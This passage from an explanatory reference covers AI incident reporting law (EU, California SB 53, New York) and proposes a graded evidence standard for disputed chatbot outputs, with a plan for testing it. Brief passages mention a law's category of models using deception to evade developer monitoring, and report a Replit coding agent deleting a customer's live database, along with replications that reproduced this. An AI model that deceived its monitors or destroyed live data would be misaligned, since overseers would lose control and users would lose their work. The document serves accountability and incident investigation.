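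The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), which should make a provider somewhat more willing to describe a damaging output while still disputing that the output caused the harm.

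### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of incident:

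- access to a model's weights, or a change to or theft of them, without permission, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

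The final 2026 version of New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition. An earlier version applied to incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage.

Most of the harmful answers that people report fall outside both laws. SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Bad advice about salt doesn't qualify, and neither does a false accusation of embezzlement or a conversation that encourages one teenager to kill himself. A chatbot that gives such an answer in an ordinary conversation isn't out of its developer's control either. Even a complete and undisputed log wouldn't bring these cases under the laws, because they are excluded for the kind of harm involved.

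The clause on deception, by contrast, requires no injury. A developer might have to report a model that hid its actions from a monitor, but not a model's answer that led to one person's death. That is defensible in laws meant to prevent catastrophes, but it leaves that person's family to rely on the courts.

### Proposals for better reporting systems

Gailmard and colleagues studied how US agencies collect reports about drugs, transport and cybersecurity. They recommend that lawmakers decide which events to report, how to keep the rules up to date, what penalties and legal protections to provide, who must report and who may do so voluntarily, and who gets access to the data. They also recommend extending existing systems where possible, so that the FDA would receive reports of failures in AI medical devices. Agencies like the FDA already know how to follow up a report, but they have little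 experience of cases in which the product may never have done what the reporter describes.

Wei and Heim compare nine industries and describe seven choices that designers of a reporting system face. One is whether the system should help people learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them. They find that few systems do both, because companies report less freely when they expect a fine. This choice also affects how much doubt about an output's origin is tolerable, since an engineer can investigate a report that is 20 percent likely to be true, but a regulator could hardly fine a company over it.

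Another choice is whether people can report anonymously. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but it makes follow-up difficult, especially with chatbots, because a provider can't easily find a conversation without knowing whose account to search. A confidential system, in which only the body that receives the report knows the person's name, would suit most users better.

The reports may also go to companies instead of government agencies. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81 percent of consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 percent told a government agency. If chatbot users behave similarly, most will complain to the company they blame. They add that some AI developers have no channel for such complaints, and that existing forms don't always record what harm occurred.

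Sidhu and colleagues published a reporting template in July 2026 that developers, users and third parties could all complete. An ID number would link the first report to later ones. One of the template's principles is that people should state whether each piece of information is known, estimated or unknown, but the form applies this only to three dates, the numbers of people affected and the economic damage.

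The template has no such boxes for the model's name and version, or for the description of what the system did. The bromism patient's doctors could have written "3.5 or 4.0" under the version, but a user with a complete export and a user with only a vague memory would describe the output in the same space, and the form wouldn't record which of these the description was based on. It also has no field for a screenshot, a shared link or a conversation ID. Adding one would be easy and would probably help an assessor more than the existing question about the model's architecture, which few users could answer.

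### When the reporter and the provider disagree

The main schemes ask for very different information about the system and its output:

| Scheme | What starts an entry or report | Information that bears on origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A published allegation | Whatever the published account contains |
| OECD monitor | News coverage | Whatever the news story contains |
| OECD framework | A submitted form | How people used the system, and which other systems were involved |
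| EU duty for high-risk systems | The provider finds a likely causal link | Product ID, serial or batch number, and software version |
| EU code for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the provider's model | Chain of events and outputs, as far as the provider can reconstruct them |
| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | A submitted form | Model name and version, and a description of what the system did |

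None of these databases or laws has a rule for deciding between a user who insists that a chatbot gave an answer and a provider that denies it. The databases can leave the matter open by calling the answer alleged. Under the European rules, the provider judges first. If it concludes that a screenshot is fake, it will see no incident to report, and the authority may never hear of the case. The five matters that Gailmard and colleagues list and the seven choices that Wei and Heim describe don't include a standard for proving that the event happened.

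Experience with cars suggests that this gap matters. Wei and Heim describe how US rules once left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over. During investigations, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave regulators confusing answers, and one later recalled vehicles for a problem it had denied.

Independent witnesses can help settle such disputes. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which reports from air traffic staff made up 7 percent of the US database and added details to another 7 percent that someone else had reported. A private conversation with a chatbot rarely has a witness, so an investigator needs access to the provider's records.

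Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office can demand information and inspect companies remotely or on site, and that it will receive incident reports from providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models. The office could therefore check a provider's denial against the logs, but the rules don't specify how it should weigh what it finds, such as whether a shared link outweighs an empty search of logs that the provider has partly deleted.

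Wei and Heim also point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. The board can't punish anyone, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part, which gives them a reason to cooperate. A similar body for AI could examine a disputed conversation with both the user and the provider present, before either had to go to court.

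## What evidence should an AI incident report carry?

Even an investigator with both the user and the provider present needs a rule for deciding what their evidence adds up to. The graded standard below is this reference's own proposal. No agency uses it, and nobody has tested it. It takes its labels from drug safety but grades three questions separately:

- Origin: did the named deployed system produce the reported output?
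- Context: did the output come from ordinary use, or did someone elicit it?
- Contribution: did the words contribute to the harm?

The context grade rates how likely it is that the output came from ordinary use, so "unlikely" means someone probably elicited it. A direct request counts as ordinary use, even if it asks for something harmful, but repeatedly rewording a request after refusals or writing instructions that forbid warnings counts as elicitation.

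The assessor grades context and contribution on the assumption that the output is genuine. Otherwise, doubts about whether a screenshot is genuine would lower all three grades, and a reader couldn't tell which of the three was weak.

### What each grade requires

| Grade | Origin | Ordinary use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The output is in the provider's log, in a transcript with a valid provider signature, or in the user's live account when the assessor opens it | A complete record, including regenerated answers, memories, custom instructions and retrieved documents, shows an ordinary request | Records from the time show that the person acted on the output and that the act caused the injury; no other explanation is plausible |
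| Probable | A full export or an independent witness supports the report, and nothing substantial contradicts it | The whole visible conversation shows an ordinary request, but some of the hidden context is missing | The timing fits, and other explanations are less likely |
| Possible | There is a screenshot or a specific first-hand account, and no strong evidence against it | What survives fits ordinary use, but elicitation would fit too | The output could have contributed, but so could other things |
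| Unlikely | Someone altered the decisive words, or a complete log has no match | The record shows repeated attempts, special instructions or planted text | The harm began first, or the person never read or believed the output |
| Not assessable | Evidence is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply more | Same | Same |

Opening the live account confirms that the AI system produced the output only if the service doesn't let users rewrite its replies. Character.AI, for example, did let users do this. If more evidence is expected, the assessor should mark the grade as provisional and give the date of the next review.

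Assessors shouldn't avoid the finding "not assessable." *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that analysts abstain from estimating how much harm AI causes if experts can't agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

### Why there is no total score

Strong proof of an injury can't make up for missing proof that the AI system produced the output, because the two concern different events. Adding scores together would obscure this. Suppose an assessor gave four points for "confirmed", three for "probable", two for "possible" and one for "unlikely". A forged screenshot of a plain question, together with a well-documented poisoning, could earn 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 points. A genuine answer that somebody read and ignored could also earn 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, even though the chatbot never gave the first answer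 and the second hurt nobody.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, denies that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI has not, however, called the quoted messages fake. A single overall grade of "probable" would hide that the two sides disagree about only part of the claim.

Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in a result by its most uncertain component. That is better than adding points, but the lowest grade can still make a claim look too strong. If "probable" means about 80 percent, a claim that rests on three "probable" grades is only 51 percent likely (0.8³). An assessor should therefore publish all three grades.

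Separate grades also make it easier to count incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for 2025 cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries. Six concerned individual people, three were safety tests in which the testers had elicited the responses, and three combined many cases into one story. If each entry had a grade for context, an analyst could leave out the safety tests when estimating the harm to ordinary users.

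### The assessor's questions

The assessor should first split the report into separate claims and write down the evidence for each. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of security incidents involving AI agents, warns of "source laundering", in which a paragraph is credited to a publisher whose article supports only one sentence of the paragraph, or none. This can easily happen with chatbot reports. For example, a news story about the bromism case is good evidence of the man's blood test but almost no evidence of what ChatGPT told him.

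If a report includes a screenshot or a specific first-hand account, the assessor rates AI origin as "possible". The assessor then asks eight questions, starting with the provider's log because it can settle whether the system produced the output and may soon be unavailable.

| Question | Effect on origin | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the provider's log have a matching entry? | Match: confirmed. No match in a complete log: unlikely. Log deleted on schedule: no change | A full entry can settle it either way |
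| 2. Is there a signed transcript, and is the signature valid? | Valid: confirmed. None: counts against the report only if the service signs every answer | Settles only what the signature covers |
| 3. Is there a complete export? | Probable; confirmed if the assessor watches the download | Probable if it shows an ordinary request and includes every branch and the custom instructions |
| 4. Did an independent witness see the output? | Up one grade, to probable at most | Up one grade if the witness saw the whole exchange |
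| 5. How often does a replay on the same version return it? | Very specific match: up one grade, to probable at most. Unspecific match: no change. Many failures: down one grade at most | Runs with and without a suspect instruction show whether it mattered |
| 6. How probable does the model find the words? | Up or down one grade, to probable at most, if the version and context are right | A poor fit may mean that some context is missing |
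| 7. Are there signs of editing? | Altered decisive words: unlikely, unless a log or signature supports them | Cropped record: possible at most |
| 8. Could the words have come from somewhere else? | Another plausible source: possible at most, unless a log or signature has confirmed the origin | Text planted in a web page or email: unlikely |

The assessor must not count the same evidence twice. A shared link and an export both come from the provider's server, so together they are hardly stronger than either alone. Two witnesses are stronger evidence than one only if neither got the story from the other.

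A few failed replays should not change the grade on question 5. Replays can also help show what led to an output, and Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) offer a good model in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuild each reported incident twice, once with the cause that the report blames and once without it, and change nothing else. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database, and the report blamed the use of the same database for development and the live site. When Wang and colleagues recreated this arrangement, current AI models wiped the data in about half of the sessions. When the software tests used a temporary database instead, the data survived all 15 sessions. This supports the reported cause, but it is not evidence of origin, because the team used today's models and had no access to Replit's logs.

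To grade contribution, the assessor should grade whether the AI's words led the person to act and whether the act caused the injury, then use the lower grade. Doctors can use an existing causality scale for the second step. For the first, the assessor looks for other places where the person could have got the idea, and for records that show when the person acted, such as a receipt or a message to a friend.

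### Three graded cases

| Case | Origin | Ordinary use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromism patient | Possible | Not assessable | Possible |
| Google screenshot about smoking while pregnant | Possible | Possible | No injury reported |
| Antibiotics (invented) | Confirmed | Unlikely | Possible |

The bromism patient's account makes the origin "possible", and his doctors' replay was not specific enough to raise that rating. The context is not assessable because several conversations would fit what he remembered. The contribution is only "possible" because only his word links ChatGPT to his use of bromide. A receipt for the sodium bromide, dated just after the conversation, would raise the contribution to "probable". *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* doesn't mention whether anyone asked him to look for the chat in his account. If he never deleted it, an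 export could replace the guesswork about the origin and context.

The screenshot about smoking while pregnant is harder to grade because Google's May 2024 statement, *AI Overviews*, denies that it is genuine without explaining why. Even an unexplained denial is some evidence that the screenshot is fake. If Google would deny a fake answer 90 percent of the time and a real one 20 percent of the time, an assessor who was 50 percent sure that the screenshot was genuine should be only 18 percent sure after the denial.

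The standard nevertheless keeps the origin at "possible", because a bare denial never lowers a grade. This rule discards some evidence, and Google was probably telling the truth. But if a bare denial could lower the grade, companies would have no reason to explain themselves, and a false denial would lower it as much as a true one. If Google had described how it searched its records and shown that they were complete, the grade would fall to "unlikely".

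In the invented case, a man reports that a chatbot told him to stop taking his antibiotics after two days, and that the infection then put him in the hospital. The provider produces the full log, which contains the reported words. The log also shows that the chatbot had told him three times to finish the tablets. He then wrote a standing instruction telling it to play a doctor who despises antibiotics and never gives warnings, and he regenerated the answer 14 times before he got the one he reported. The provider gets the same advice in 12 of 200 replays with that instruction and in none of 200 without it.

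The advice is confirmed to have come from the system, but ordinary use is unlikely to produce it. The bad answer appeared in 12 of 200 runs, or 6 percent, so a user who sees 15 answers has about a 60 percent chance of getting it at least once. The man's persistence therefore explains much of why he got it. The advice never appeared in the 200 runs without such an instruction, which suggests that people without one would get it less than 1.5 percent of the time.

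The contribution is only "possible". He stopped the tablets the next morning, but he had told his sister the day before that he meant to. The provider could fairly object if a newspaper presented this as the system's normal behavior. The provider would still have something to fix, since its safeguards ought to protect someone looking for permission to stop a treatment.

### How much evidence each decision needs

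The grades become useful when somebody has to act on them. These minimums are judgments about the cost of each kind of mistake, and other people might reasonably set them higher or lower:

| Decision | Origin | Ordinary use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the provider to preserve its records | Any grade | Any grade | Any grade |
| Issue an early warning | Possible | Any grade | Any grade, if the harm could be serious |
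| Pause a feature for a short time | Probable, or possible in several independent reports | Possible | Possible |
| Publicly accuse the provider | Probable | Probable, if the accusation is about ordinary users | Probable, if the accusation includes the injury |
| Withdraw a product for good | Confirmed | Probable | Probable |
| Seek damages | Confirmed | Probable | Probable |

An early warning can be issued when the AI system's involvement is only "possible", because the warning requires little of anyone. It should describe the output as reported and state which part of the evidence is weakest. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* has a similar rule for its lowest class of evidence, which includes unverified inference and statements found only in an AI-generated answer. Under that rule, such evidence may be used to raise questions but not to establish facts.

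A short pause, like the one that US officials recommended for RotaShield, needs less than a permanent withdrawal, since the provider can reverse it.

Courts apply their own rules on damages, so the last row is only a guide for someone deciding whether to sue. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. If "confirmed" means 97 percent and "probable" means 80 percent, a claim that meets the row's minimum grades is 62 percent likely overall. With "probable" for all three, it would be only 51 percent likely.

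### What each party owes the others

Anyone reporting a harmful output should save whatever records exist, delete nothing more, and submit the whole conversation if they can. They should also mention any custom instructions and regenerated answers, and separate what they remember from what they have on record. They don't need to know the model's version or explain why it failed.

The provider should preserve the conversation within two working days of a specific request. It should also keep the hidden instructions, filters and settings in force at the time, because the log may not explain the answer without them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that reveals unauthorized changes and recording who opens them. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators access to the model version involved in the incident, running in the same environment.

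A provider that denies an output should send a reasoned reply within 15 days, the time that EU law allows for reporting most serious incidents. The reply should state:

- which accounts, dates and phrases it searched
- what it had already deleted for that period
- which deployed system was in use, and whether it has changed since
- who is responsible for the answer, and whether that person would swear to it
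- which parts it is withholding, and why

Privacy is a good reason to withhold parts of a conversation, but the privacy concern needs to be specific. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, according to The Canadian Press, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley called OpenAI's "blanket" request to seal the logs "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the province nor the police had asked for secrecy.

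The body that receives the report should ask the provider to preserve the records on the day the report arrives, before assigning any grades. It should publish the three grades with the evidence for each, and correct them when new evidence comes in. It should also check sources beyond news coverage. When Wang and colleagues had AI agents check 253 records of incidents involving AI agents against the most detailed source available, 168 were right, 76 needed a correction, 2 conflicted with their sources and 7 remained unconfirmed. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

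### Objections

Injured people may find any standard of evidence a burden. Someone recovering from psychosis can't be expected to export a JSON file, and Sidhu and colleagues note that little work has been done on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report. A plain description is therefore enough to rate a report "possible", and that rating is enough to justify a warning and a request to preserve the log. The body that receives the report, not the patient, should ask the technical questions. Some unfairness remains. If a user has died and nobody can open their account, a true report may never rise above "possible", and the family may see a warning issued but receive no compensation.

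Providers could also exploit the standard by withholding their logs. The estate of Suzanne Adams says it faces this problem, and Fortune (2025) reports that the chats her son made public contain no specific conversation about killing her. To discourage withholding, the assessor should raise the disputed grade by one step, to "probable" at most, if the provider still has the record, receives a specific request and refuses without a specific reason. If providers would withhold 60 percent of damaging logs and 20 percent of harmless ones, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 3, enough to raise an assessor's estimate that the log is damaging from 50 to 75 percent. A refusal shouldn't raise the grade to "confirmed", because some companies refuse everyone out of habit or legal caution.

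The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers liability for defective products, including software. McDermott's *Key Features of the New EU Product Liability Directive* explains that, under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that a claim is plausible can obtain the defendant's evidence. The law firm CMS quotes Article 10, under which a court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant "fails to disclose relevant evidence". That presumption concerns the defect, so a court might still want separate evidence that the chatbot gave the answer. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq, the rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so they won't help people harmed by older systems.

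Forgers can use a published standard to learn what to fake. They can already reach "possible" with a fake screenshot, and a careful forger could reach "probable" with an edited export. "Confirmed" is hard to fake because it requires evidence from the provider's own systems. Assessors can make "probable" harder to fake by asking the user to open the live account whenever one exists. The bigger danger is that many easily made fakes could each reach "possible" and together look like a pattern, so "several independent reports" must mean reports from people with no visible connection to each other, made before any publicity.

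Five labels may also suggest more precision than anyone has, and the percentages used above for "probable" and "confirmed" are assumptions. But without labels, editors would still have to judge how strong the evidence is. They already do this when they choose between "said" and "reportedly said", and readers can't see their reasons. Researchers could test whether the labels are informative.

### How to find out whether the scale works

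Such a test needs cases in which the researchers know the truth. They could run an open model on their own servers, so they have every log, and prepare 400 case files. In 150, volunteers would report odd or wrong answers from ordinary use. In another 100, volunteers would deliberately prompt the model to give such answers and not disclose this in their reports. The other 150 would be fakes, made by altering web pages, editing exports, using other models or inventing the output. The forgers should read the standard first and earn a bonus for every fake accepted as real, which would also test the objection about tailored forgeries.

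The experiment can't involve real injuries, so it needs a harmless substitute to test whether the chatbot contributed to an outcome. In some sessions, the chatbot could recommend a made-up brand of tea, and the volunteers would later choose from a list that includes it. A few people might pick it by chance, and a group that never saw the recommendation would show how often that happens. Any picks beyond that rate would probably be due to the chatbot.

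Twelve raters from different professions, none of whom helped write the standard, would grade the files independently. As a real assessor might, they would see the full log for some files and an export, a screenshot or an account from month-old memory for others. If three raters grade each file, each rater gets 100 files, which would take about 33 hours at 20 minutes per file. Another 12 raters would judge the same files without the scale.

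The scale fails if any of the following happens:

- Most of the raters confirm the origin of even one fake.
- Reports with a "probable" origin turn out to be genuine no more often than those with a "possible" one.
- More than a fifth of the ratings of genuine reports that rest on memory alone are "unlikely".
- Two raters are more than one grade apart on origin or context in over 10 percent of comparisons.
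- Raters without the scale do just as well.

The study needs that many fakes because a smaller number would leave too much uncertainty about how often fakes get through. If none of 40 fakes gets through, the true rate could still be about 7 percent, but if none of 150 does, it is probably below 2 percent.

Kappa alone wouldn't be enough to measure agreement, as Gallagher and colleagues found with their drug scale, the Liverpool tool. In their first 40 cases, it had a slightly higher kappa than the Naranjo scale. But every pair of assessors using the Liverpool tool differed by more than one category on 5 to 20 percent of cases, while 17 of the 21 pairs using the Naranjo scale never differed by that much. A family that gets "probable" from one assessor and "unlikely" from another would care more about that disagreement than about average agreement.

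The researchers should also expect their first version to fail, and keep the cases they use to fix it out of the final test. With an early draft of the Liverpool tool, 85 percent of assessments came out as "definite." After Gallagher and colleagues revised it, kappa was only 0.27 and 0.13 on two new sets of ten cases, and they had to revise it again.

Even with a good result, the share of highly graded reports that are genuine would depend on how common fakes are. Suppose 80 percent of genuine reports and 10 percent of fakes are graded "probable" or better for origin. If half of all reports are fake, 89 percent of those that reach this level are genuine. If nine in ten are fake, as might happen after a story goes viral, that share falls to 47 percent. The researchers should therefore publish the likelihood ratio for each grade, which is 8 in this example, so that each receiving body can combine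 it with its own estimate of how many reports are fake.
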